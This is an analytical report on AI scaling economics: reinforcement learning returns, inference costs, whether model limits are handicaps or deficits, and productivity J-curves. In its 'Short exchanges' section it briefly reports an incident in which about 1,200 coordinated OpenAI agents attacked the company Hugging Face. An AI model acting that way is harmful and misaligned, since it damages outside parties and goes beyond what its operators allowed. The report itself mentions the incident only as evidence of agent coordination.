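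He then estimates how much reinforcement learning would match a full GPT generation, which has usually meant about 100 times more pre-training compute. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, he says that matching this would take about 1,000 times the test-time compute, or three OOMs. He doubles the OOMs to get six, a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning. The 1,000-fold estimate is the weakest step. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute for each OOM of training, the total would be 4.8 OOMs, or about 60,000 times. Either increase is far out of reach once reinforcement learning makes up most of the training cost.

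Ord at first linked these poor returns to how little a model learns from reinforcement learning. It often gets only a pass or fail after thousands of tokens, whereas in pre-training it learns from every token. In the comments under *How Well Does RL Scale?*, one reader pointed out that a constant disadvantage would move the line to the right without making it flatter, and suggested that part of the slope could come from answers getting longer during training. Ord worked through the arithmetic. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, the length of an answer rose steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps, which would halve the slope.

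The same reader guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, well below Ord's figure of a million. Developers could also keep answers short during training, but they have had little reason to while good training problems have been scarcer than compute.

Another reader objected that test-time compute can't replace reinforcement learning, because an older model stops improving after a certain amount of thinking and more reinforcement learning raises the level at which it stops. The reader doubted that the pre-trained version of xAI's Grok 4 could match the finished model just by thinking 100 times longer. Ord agreed that training makes long reasoning useful, but argued that the benefit comes only when someone also pays for the tokens, so reinforcement learning doesn't avoid rising costs per use. The two disagree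 little about the mechanism and much more about what users will pay.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an example with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning techniques, $2 million of post-training could bring a $20 million base model to the same performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million.

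OpenAI could have applied these techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks it chose a smaller model because experiments on a large one take more time and compute, good post-training data was limited, and it was under pressure from competitors. The smaller model saved compute only in the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

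Epoch AI also estimated that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. On Ord's figures, tripling post-training compute would be worth less than a 1.5-fold increase in pre-training compute. The estimates may describe different stages of post-training. Initial training in long reasoning brings a large gain, and Ord's slopes describe the gains from further training.

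According to both accounts, post-training could not stay cheap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training spending in the example above would rise from $2 million to $20 million in four months, matching pre-training, and to $200 million in eight. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that this pace could not last much more than a year.

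Ord describes the same limit with Grok 4. A chart from its July 2025 launch suggests that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From there, ten times more reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10) ÷ 2, or 5.5. By his estimate, the industry had already scaled reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling total training compute. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by about a million. For Grok 4, he estimates that this would take five new data centres for every chip in the original one, and five years of the world's electricity. The dollar cost may grow faster than the FLOP, because chips are less busy during reinforcement learning. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that they reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% in pre-training.

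### What later models suggest

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs and to use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and The Next Web covered it under the headline *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. In its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to large investments in pre-training and alignment as well as reinforcement learning. Both releases are consistent with the forecast, but this evidence doesn't establish whether GPT-6's training run was larger than GPT-4.5's.

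Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, went through a similar cycle more openly. The marketing firm Digital Applied, a secondary source whose claims need some caution, says that Cursor made Composer 1.5 by scaling reinforcement learning 20-fold on an existing base model, and that the post-training took more compute than the base model's pre-training. Cursor writes that the later Composer 2.5 uses the same open base model as Composer 2, Kimi K2.5, and that it is now training a much larger model from scratch with 10 times more total compute. Reinforcement learning on an existing base model improved Cursor's models a lot, but the company evidently didn't think that was enough.

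Paying for larger runs will get harder too. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the leading laboratories had been able to grow their compute faster than the world's total because they started with a small share of it. Within a few years, that growth may depend on how many chips the whole industry can make.

### A bargain for one task and a loss for another

Training costs can be spread over every user, unlike test-time costs. Suppose a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 and makes the model write 20 times as many tokens. The base model cost $50 million to train, and its tokens cost $10 per million. Without the technique, it uses 100,000 tokens to attempt a hard proof and 1,000 to answer a short query. Training a model with ten times the compute instead would cost another $450 million. Parameters grow roughly with the square root of training compute, so the larger model would have about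 three times as many, and each token would cost about 3.2 times as much.

| | One hard proof | A billion short queries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | $1 | $10 million |
| Plain model with the technique | $20 | $200 million |
| Model with 10 times the training compute | $3.20, plus $450 million for training | $32 million, plus $450 million for training |

The technique is good value for the proof, since a success costs about $200 even if nine attempts in ten fail. For the short queries, it adds $190 million to the bill, and the plain model would have answered most of them correctly. Even if every query needed the better model, training it would become cheaper than using the technique after about 2.7 billion queries, or less than three days at a billion queries a day.

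A developer can avoid much of the loss by using long thinking only for hard questions. So whether the technique is worth using depends on the mix of tasks, and a compute-equivalent gain measured on maths problems doesn't reflect that mix.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Real prices have moved in both directions at once. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined historical token prices with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. It compared models that offered the best score for their price. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, was also about 5-fold, but with only 13 data points it is compatible with no fall.

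The cost of running whichever model had the highest score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls to a tenth, but the next improvement takes 100 times as many tokens, the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen if spending had stayed the same. On GPQA Diamond, progress among the best-value models was about half as fast once they controlled for price. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the slowdown was only 15 to 20%. The GPQA Diamond result supports Ord, but the AIME result seems hard to reconcile with his finding that longer answers gave 92% of the gain on similar problems. However, Ord compared two models from a single company, whereas Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over 19 months, long enough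 for cheap models to learn the same kind of reasoning.

### The hourly cost of an agent

Agents cost more than chatbots because they take many steps. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a chart from METR to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. If an agent costs $26 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $13. The human software engineers in the chart cost about $120 an hour.

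At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, agents cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3. They cost much more near the limit of their ability. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The cost of o3 reached $350 an hour at its time horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it fails half the time.

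Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs rise as time horizons grow. His data covered few models, and METR had only estimated prices for OpenAI's, which may overstate their cost several times over. If the pattern is real, the trend in time horizons shows what agents can do at any price, and affordable agents will lag behind it.

The last bit of performance can be expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long tasks in AI research and development. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average of $89.90 a task, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Two other models scored lower but cost about $4 a task. Scaffolds also add to the cost. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, found that splitting a task among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on how the models tended to behave.

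In Aschenbrenner's picture of a model that thinks for millions of tokens, the thinking alone is affordable. At $50 per million output tokens, the highest list price in that study, three million tokens cost $150, which is very little for months of human thought. But an agent usually rereads its earlier work at each step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that in coding tasks these input tokens cost more in total than the text the agent writes, even with discounts for text the system has already processed.

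Nobody has a good measure of how the price of a completed task is changing. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) attempts to build an index, but its estimates are compatible with either a large fall or a large rise. Its token counts for each model come only from the summer of 2026, so it has to assume that the model used the same number in earlier months.

### How long the cost lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord. It accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that the hardest new tasks will be expensive at first. But it disputes how long they will stay expensive, because developers can distil large models into smaller ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them more efficiently on better chips.

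Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs overall fall 5 to 10 times a year. If a job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

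At these rates, a technique that uses 20 times as many tokens would cost as much in 16 to 22 months as a plain answer costs today. If o3 really cost $350 an hour, an agent with the same ability would match the human price in six to eight months. Epoch AI adds that the decline in cost may slow, because models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so costs may be falling more slowly than they appear to be.

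Epoch AI also considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. Ord read his slopes from a few points on graphs without numbers, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scales than o1's, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as steeply as another. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of training costs. These are good reasons to doubt that the figure is constant, though they don't show what it is now.

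Ord appears not to have published a direct answer, although Epoch AI thanks him for comments on the piece. His replies to readers in October 2025 already contained part of an answer. He wrote that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI, and he doubted that most would go above $10 a day, which over a year is more than people spend on a computer and a phone. Developers could therefore raise the compute behind each query about tenfold, and after that only as fast as efficiency improves. He assumed that efficiency improves about threefold (0.5 orders of magnitude) a year. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for better algorithms is also about threefold, but the price of a given score fell faster because hardware improved and competition cut margins. By their figures, there is more room for growth than Ord assumed, but far less than the thousandfold increase in test-time compute that he thinks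 a GPT generation would require.

One of those readers thought customers would pay much more for agents that could finish longer and more valuable tasks. Ord thought this plausible for some specialist work, such as coding, but was sceptical even there.

Ord's latest forecast is milder than his essays might suggest. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he wrote that reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that companies had enough compute for another tenfold after that. He expected only a little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable slowdown from 2027, after which scaling would matter perhaps half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020. He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising as developers spent more on each task. A rising time horizon would therefore not count against his view unless the cost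 of reaching it stayed proportional to human wages.

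## The view that the limits are real deficits, not handicaps

Several well-known critics think language models lack abilities that people have, such as learning from experience, and that no prompt, tool or scaffold will supply them. They reject the comparison to a hobbled horse, which can run as soon as someone removes the strap tying its legs together. Forecasters need to know which view is right, because a handicap can disappear within months at little cost, whereas a deficit may last until someone finds a new method.

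### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed both Schulman and Aschenbrenner, made the most detailed case for a deficit in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce his podcast, and found it hard to get humanlike work out of them. He concluded that large companies were holding back from using the models because the models lacked some fundamental abilities, not because managers were stodgy.

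On this view, the main deficit is continual learning, which means improving from experience after training ends. A human editor gets better with practice because she notices her mistakes and learns what the audience likes, but a model starts every session with the same weights. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, however good the notes were, so by this analogy better prompts don't solve the problem.

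In December, Patel (2025) applied the argument to the AI laboratories, which were paying to train models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But a company that expects humanlike learners in five years can still make money from Excel skills in the meantime. Even so, the spending suggests that the laboratories don't expect such learners very soon.

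Patel later pointed to how much data models need. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Models also need specialised data. Data companies advertise for people to convert old documents into polished Word files or write realistic legal filings, and Patel says each skill takes hundreds of such experts. If developers have to teach skills one at a time like this, they are not freeing a general ability the model already had.

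### Missing parts and unreliable steps

Andrej Karpathy, who built nanochat, told Patel in October 2025 that useful agents would take a decade. He said to think of an agent as "an employee or an intern that you would hire" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models fell short of that standard, he said, because they could not use a computer well, did not remember what people told them, and were not intelligent enough. He compared the Transformer to one kind of brain tissue and suggested that other parts were still missing, such as an equivalent of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories.

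His best example came from nanochat, whose code is unusual. According to the transcript on Willison's blog, the models "kept misunderstanding the code" because they had too much memory of how people on the internet normally do things. This doesn't fit the hobbling picture well, because the trouble came from what the models had learned in pre-training, and giving them freer use of that knowledge would not have helped.

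Karpathy called the problems "tractable" but difficult. In October 2026, Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reported his more recent claim that a tiny group now has agents that finish in weeks what would have taken highly experienced professionals years. He said most professionals "still see only a modest uplift". That could be because they have weaker models, or because the deficits he described matter more in their work than in programming and maths. His comments don't show which explanation is right.

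Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, sees reliability as the main problem. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that deep learning works best when rough results will do and little is at stake, and that dependable systems would need to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The title has not held up well, because models have improved so much since then. Reliability still matters, though, because errors add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and one wrong step ruins the result, it will finish a 30-step task about 21% of the time and a 100-step task less than 1% of the time.

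Unreliability is sometimes easy to reduce. If a scaffold in the same example caught and corrected four out of five errors, the agent's success rate on the 30-step task would rise from 21% to 74%. This works in programming, where tests find many mistakes, but much less well when nobody can quickly tell whether a step was wrong, as with most business decisions.

### Objections to language models as such

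Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has a broader objection. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He thinks predicting text cannot give a system a good enough grasp of the physical world, and favours "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change. If he is right, the fault lies in the kind of model, and better memory or tools would not fix it.

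In a November 2025 interview with Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made the narrower criticism that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He too expected progress to depend on new research ideas as well as scale.

Transformer notes that scaling is still working very well, and that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon. LeCun's sentence is also a weaker objection to Aschenbrenner than it seems, because Aschenbrenner never claimed that scaling alone would be enough. They disagree about whether a language model with all the right additions would be. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* takes the most extreme position, that language models have made no progress on six problems, including planning, continual learning and reliability. That is hard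 to reconcile with the long projects that agents now complete, even if none of the six is solved.

### The case for latent ability

Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, argues the opposite in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an Interconnects essay from the time of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5. He says post-training extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then makes the car much faster through better aerodynamics. His team raised the average score of an open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 on its post-training tests while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged.

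Lambert's strongest evidence comes from maths. Developers once tried to teach models maths by fine-tuning them on worked solutions, and one project used up to 14.3 million examples. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems then gave far better results. Training a base model on some maths problems could also raise its scores on other tests of reasoning. It is hard to see how so few problems could teach so much unless the models already had much of the ability.

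But a few thousand problems can involve a lot of practice. Patel notes that with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. At 1,000 attempts each, 5,000 problems give 5 million attempts, about a third of the 14.3 million examples in the older project. Reinforcement learning still has the advantage that people don't need to write the solutions.

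Lambert and Patel both accept that reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a billion attempts, that chance falls to about one in a million. Lambert would call the first ability latent. The model also has the second ability in a sense, but no developer could draw it out with reinforcement learning without first supplying examples. Patel thinks this is why the laboratories buy so much expert data.

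Lambert rejects the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that models learn almost everything in pre-training and that a small set of examples is enough to teach them how to present it. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, though he expected drawing out existing ones to remain more efficient in the near future. According to Patel, companies that supply expert data were earning billions of dollars a year by mid-2026, so the balance may already have moved towards teaching new skills.

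### A test for telling the two apart

Forecasters can classify a limit by what it takes to remove it, even though they may never be able to say whether the ability was "really there" before training. A limit is a handicap if a cheap change removes it without much new training and the improvement carries across many kinds of task. It is a deficit if removing it takes large-scale training or a new method. A reasonable threshold for "cheap" is 1% of the cost of the original training run, since most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed cost less than that.

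The test measures how much money and time it takes to remove a limit, which is what forecasters need to know. Even if heavy training draws out a latent ability, as Lambert believes, it would take as much money and time as teaching a new one. A cheap change can also make a limit less troublesome without removing it, as a notebook does for someone with amnesia. Counting such workarounds as solutions would make almost every limit look like a handicap.

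Aschenbrenner listed five ways in which the models of 2024 were "still incredibly hobbled". By late 2026, they had turned out quite differently.

| Limit in 2024 | Late 2026 | What it took | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking before speaking | Largely gone | Reasoning training, very cheap at first | Handicap |
| Only short exchanges | Agents can work for days on well-defined problems | Large-scale reinforcement learning, with scaffolds | Deficit, largely removed |
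| No computer use | Models can operate a computer but are unreliable | Tools for access, then heavy training for skill | Deficit, partly removed |
| No long-term memory | Notes stored outside the model, whose weights stay fixed | Scaffolds | Deficit, with a workaround |
| No personal context | Models can read a user's files but learn little from working with them | Scaffolds and connections to other software | Handicap for information, deficit for learned skill |

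### Thinking before speaking

Reasoning training is the clearest success for the hobbling picture. Situational Awareness had suggested that "a small amount of RL" might be enough, and OpenAI's o1 largely confirmed this within months. Ord estimates that the first round of reasoning training added only about 1% to the cost of training. It helped on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined.

The test counts the original limit on reasoning as a handicap, even though reasoning training could be called a new method, which would make the limit a deficit. Reinforcement learning was an old technique, and developers applied it to models they already had. Continued improvement in reasoning, however, has taken much more reinforcement learning.

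### Short exchanges

Aschenbrenner wanted models that could go away for a day or a week and come back with a finished report or piece of code. Some models now do much of this. Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #188* and *AI #191*, OpenAI also offers an always-on agent called Dots, and Anthropic has a similar product called Claude Duet.

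Agents have also become better at working together. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* discusses an alarming incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them coordinated through a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Pathways AI thinks this coordination probably came from training many agents together. If so, it is a new skill that took new training.

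A small amount of reinforcement learning was not enough to overcome these limits. Patel describes the laboratories betting on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of RL environments, simulated workplaces where a model can practise. Better scaffolds helped, but models also had to learn to keep going after errors. By the test, being limited to short exchanges was a deficit, which heavy training has largely removed, at least for tasks with a clear goal.

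It is less clear how far the improvement extends. Pathways AI says that models can have "sub-intern level judgement" even within software engineering, where they have had the most practice. Patel cites a comment by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a model may do worse on long contexts if developers trained it on short ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks does not automatically transfer to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

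### Using a computer

Aschenbrenner expected computer use to be the most straightforward change. Giving models access to a computer did turn out to be easy, since a scaffold can send the model a picture of the screen and the model can reply with a click or some text to type. Getting models to use a computer well has been much harder.

OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark that tests agents on computer tasks. When it launched in June 2026, the full-completion score was 20.6%. Partial-credit scores are a different measure, because they also reward an agent for getting part of the way. Suppose the invented agent above, which gets each of 30 steps right 95% of the time, stops at its first mistake. It would fully complete about 21% of tasks but get through about half of the steps on average, so its partial-credit score would be about 50%. An employer who needs the expense claim submitted will care much more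 about the full-completion score. The 20.6% predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models may well do better.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also from June 2026, Patel asks why progress in computer use has been slow. Computer use looks well suited to reinforcement learning, because it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item. He mentions that models see less high-quality visual data in pre-training and that video quickly fills the context, but he gives the most weight to what he calls "grindability". A thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

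Developers can get around this by building copies of Gmail, Slack and other common applications, which so far takes a lot of human work. Patel expects rapid progress once AI can write accurate copies itself. He may be right, but that progress would come from large-scale training in thousands of simulated applications. Computer use therefore counts as a deficit under the test, and Aschenbrenner's expectation for it was clearly too optimistic.

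### Long-term memory

Models still don't learn from use in the way people do. Developers freeze the weights after training, as Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* (2026) explains, so nothing a model reads after its release changes them. Products offer memory through a scaffold outside the model, which saves notes in text files and inserts them into the context when they seem relevant. Pathways AI calls the results "janky", citing a case where Claude answered a question about fruit flies and then explained how it was relevant to the user's job search.

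The best argument for treating the lack of memory as a handicap is that a long enough context could make up for it. People often say that new employees take six months to become productive, so a model that could keep six months of work in its context might not need to change its weights. At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, six months of 40-hour weeks is only about 2 million words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in more than a million tokens in 2024.

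Storage alone is not enough. Performance tends to fall as the context grows, and recordings of meetings or screens take up far more space than text. Patel's main objection is that the KV cache, a model's stored record of every token in its context, grows with everything the model reads. He doubts that it could keep expanding as the model learned from more and more users. He also argues that compressing what they learn helps people to generalise. A model with a perfect record of a year's meetings might still not have learned how to run a meeting.

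Researchers are working on ways to update the weights instead. Mint describes a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own training notes and then trains on them. A model with 1 billion parameters went from solving none of a set of puzzles to more than 70%. But puzzles have clear answers, and learning a job means absorbing months of vague feedback without losing older skills.

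Neural networks are prone to such losses, known as catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He points to the ideas behind the "continual backprop" algorithm, which keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so that it can go on learning. Sutton has an incentive to sound confident, since he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

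Mint's columnist thinks only safety concerns are holding the laboratories back, because a model that keeps changing may soon differ from the one evaluators tested. Sutton and Javed's project suggests the science is unfinished too. Either way, the easy fix has been a workaround, and long-term memory remains a deficit.

### Personal context

The models of 2024 were generic chatbots that had almost no information about the person or company using them. Much of this was a handicap in the strict sense, because the models could use the relevant documents as soon as someone supplied them. Companies now connect models to their files and messages, and Anthropic's Claude Tag works as a shared agent for a whole team in Slack. This required no new base model, and it helps with any task that depends on finding the right information.

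A new employee also learns things that no document contains, such as which clients need a phone call or what a particular editor considers a good cut. Learning these things depends on long-term memory. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". He had been trying to get this kind of help for at least a year and a half.

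In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Mowshowitz stressed an advantage of software over people. Once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, "that's it, it's done." A good prompt or scaffold stays in place, whereas a person who leaves a job takes the skill along. It can therefore be worth spending weeks on the setup for a task that many people repeat, or fine-tuning a model for it. This is less useful for a job whose requirements keep changing, because someone would have to keep updating the setup.

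### Can narrow systems remove the deficits?

Patel still thinks the deficits are real, but he no longer thinks they make AGI distant. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could discover how to build AGI while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child. Less than a year later, he wrote that AI might be only months or a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away.

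Patel changed his mind because AI systems solved hundreds of significant problems in mathematics, where a proof is right or wrong, without showing much ability to ask important new questions. He thinks AI research is similar and suits these systems even better, because laboratories care more about whether a method works than about the theory behind it. He also cites a METR report which found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. On this argument, a system that can't learn a video editor's job could still help invent the method that lets its successor learn it.

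Cindy Wu objects that improving a score is easier than finding the right thing to score. In response, Patel proposes several general measures, including how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters a new video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Text prediction would be a poor guide to the remaining deficits, since post-training and tools barely affect it. A new game is a much better test of learning, but it takes hours and has clear rules, while a job takes months to learn and the feedback is often late and ambiguous. Patel made this point in June, when he argued that models can't practise building a business or winning an election inside a data centre. An automated researcher trying to fix continual learning would have the same difficulty, because each attempt might take months to evaluate.

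## The view that the missing pieces lie in firms, not models

Patel blamed the models for how little large companies used them, whereas economists who study earlier technologies tend to look at the companies first. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, although the motors worked well, because their owners had not yet made the complementary investments needed to make the motors profitable. On this view, a laboratory may unhobble a model in a few months, but thousands of firms then need years to work out how to use it.

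### Complementary inventions

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a class of inventions they called general-purpose technologies. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) summarise these as technologies that spread through the whole economy, keep improving, and lead their users to make further inventions. They think AI probably qualifies.

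The need for further inventions causes the delay. A faster chip is little use to a bank until someone writes banking software that needs it, and few people will write that software until the chip is cheap. Each improvement in the technology makes more of these inventions worthwhile, and each invention brings the technology's makers more customers. The cycle takes time because different people do the two kinds of work.

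Paul David's 1990 study of electrification is the standard example. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave the machines their own motors and laid out the factory in the order of the work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor retell the story and add that factories also had to change how they organised, hired and trained people, and could learn how only by experiment. Electricity hardly showed up in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

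### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 Robert Solow made a similar complaint about computers, which he could see everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think such puzzles come partly from a gap in the accounts. A firm's accountants record a computer as an investment, but they mostly record the six months its staff spend working out how to use it as wages, even though that work also gives the firm something valuable.

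A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, 20 of them stop making goods to redesign the firm's processes around AI, organise its data and train their colleagues.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Recorded output per year | $10 million | $8 million | $11 million |
| Unrecorded assets built per year | None | $2 million | None |
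| Recorded output per worker | $100,000 | $80,000 | $110,000 |

In the first two years, statisticians see the same 100 people producing 20% less. But nobody has become less efficient, because the firm has also built assets worth $2 million each year. From the third year, the statisticians see output per worker 10% above where it started, and this overstates the gain in efficiency. The extra $1 million is the return on $4 million of assets that they don't know about. If the firm had bought a $4 million machine, they would have credited the extra output to the machine. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. (A useful technology should also bring a real gain in efficiency, which the example leaves out.)

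Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the error in the growth rate of a whole economy. For a single kind of capital, it is:

True productivity growth − measured growth = (q − 1) × s × (i − k)

Here q is the value of the assets, including hidden ones, that come with each recorded dollar of investment, and s is recorded investment as a share of output. Investment grows at rate i, and the existing capital stock grows at rate k. Suppose each recorded dollar brings $3 of assets, $2 of them hidden, and recorded AI investment is 1% of output. If investment grows 40% a year and the stock grows 15%, official figures understate annual growth by 2 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. If investment growth later falls to 5% while the stock still grows 15%, the error becomes −0.002, and official growth is 0.2 points too high. The error is zero when investment and the stock grow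 at the same rate, even if firms keep building hidden assets.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate q from firms' stock market values, attributing any value above that of a firm's recorded assets to hidden assets and the cost of adjusting. In their regressions, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with about $1.90 to $3 of market value. Applying this method to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

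In the 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much hidden AI investment it would take to explain the whole slowdown in US growth, from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017. Firms would have needed about $107 billion of it in 2017, or 2.7 to 4.1 times what they recorded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues called this "not implausible" for 2017 but unlikely for the years before, when firms spent far less on AI. In a later draft, they describe the AI effects as "small but growing".

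This view is hard to test, mainly because nobody observes the hidden assets directly. High share prices can also come from monopoly power or from excitement about AI. A firm whose AI project is failing shows the same dip in productivity as a firm that is building something valuable, and only the later rise distinguishes them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention the rival explanation that the promise of the new technology is unfounded. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that models are still hobbled.

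### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same history to AI. By calling AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it will affect society as earlier technologies did, through a long series of steps that people control. Even electricity and the internet are normal technologies in this sense. They therefore expect transformative economic effects to take decades, even if the models improve very quickly.

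*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods, such as large language models, from progress in applications, the products people build with those methods. Adoption comes next, when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, sometimes after changes to organisations, norms and laws. Narayanan's slides on the essay give a language model as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. In these terms, Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude of progress in methods and then infers an economic effect that depends on all the later steps.

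Each step has its own speed limit. AlphaZero learned within hours to play board games better than any human, because it could play millions of games against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by learning from experience, but they took more than two decades, because a car's mistakes on a real road can kill people. Mistakes in booking travel or answering customers are much less dangerous, but they are still serious enough that companies can't let an agent learn by trial and error on real customers.

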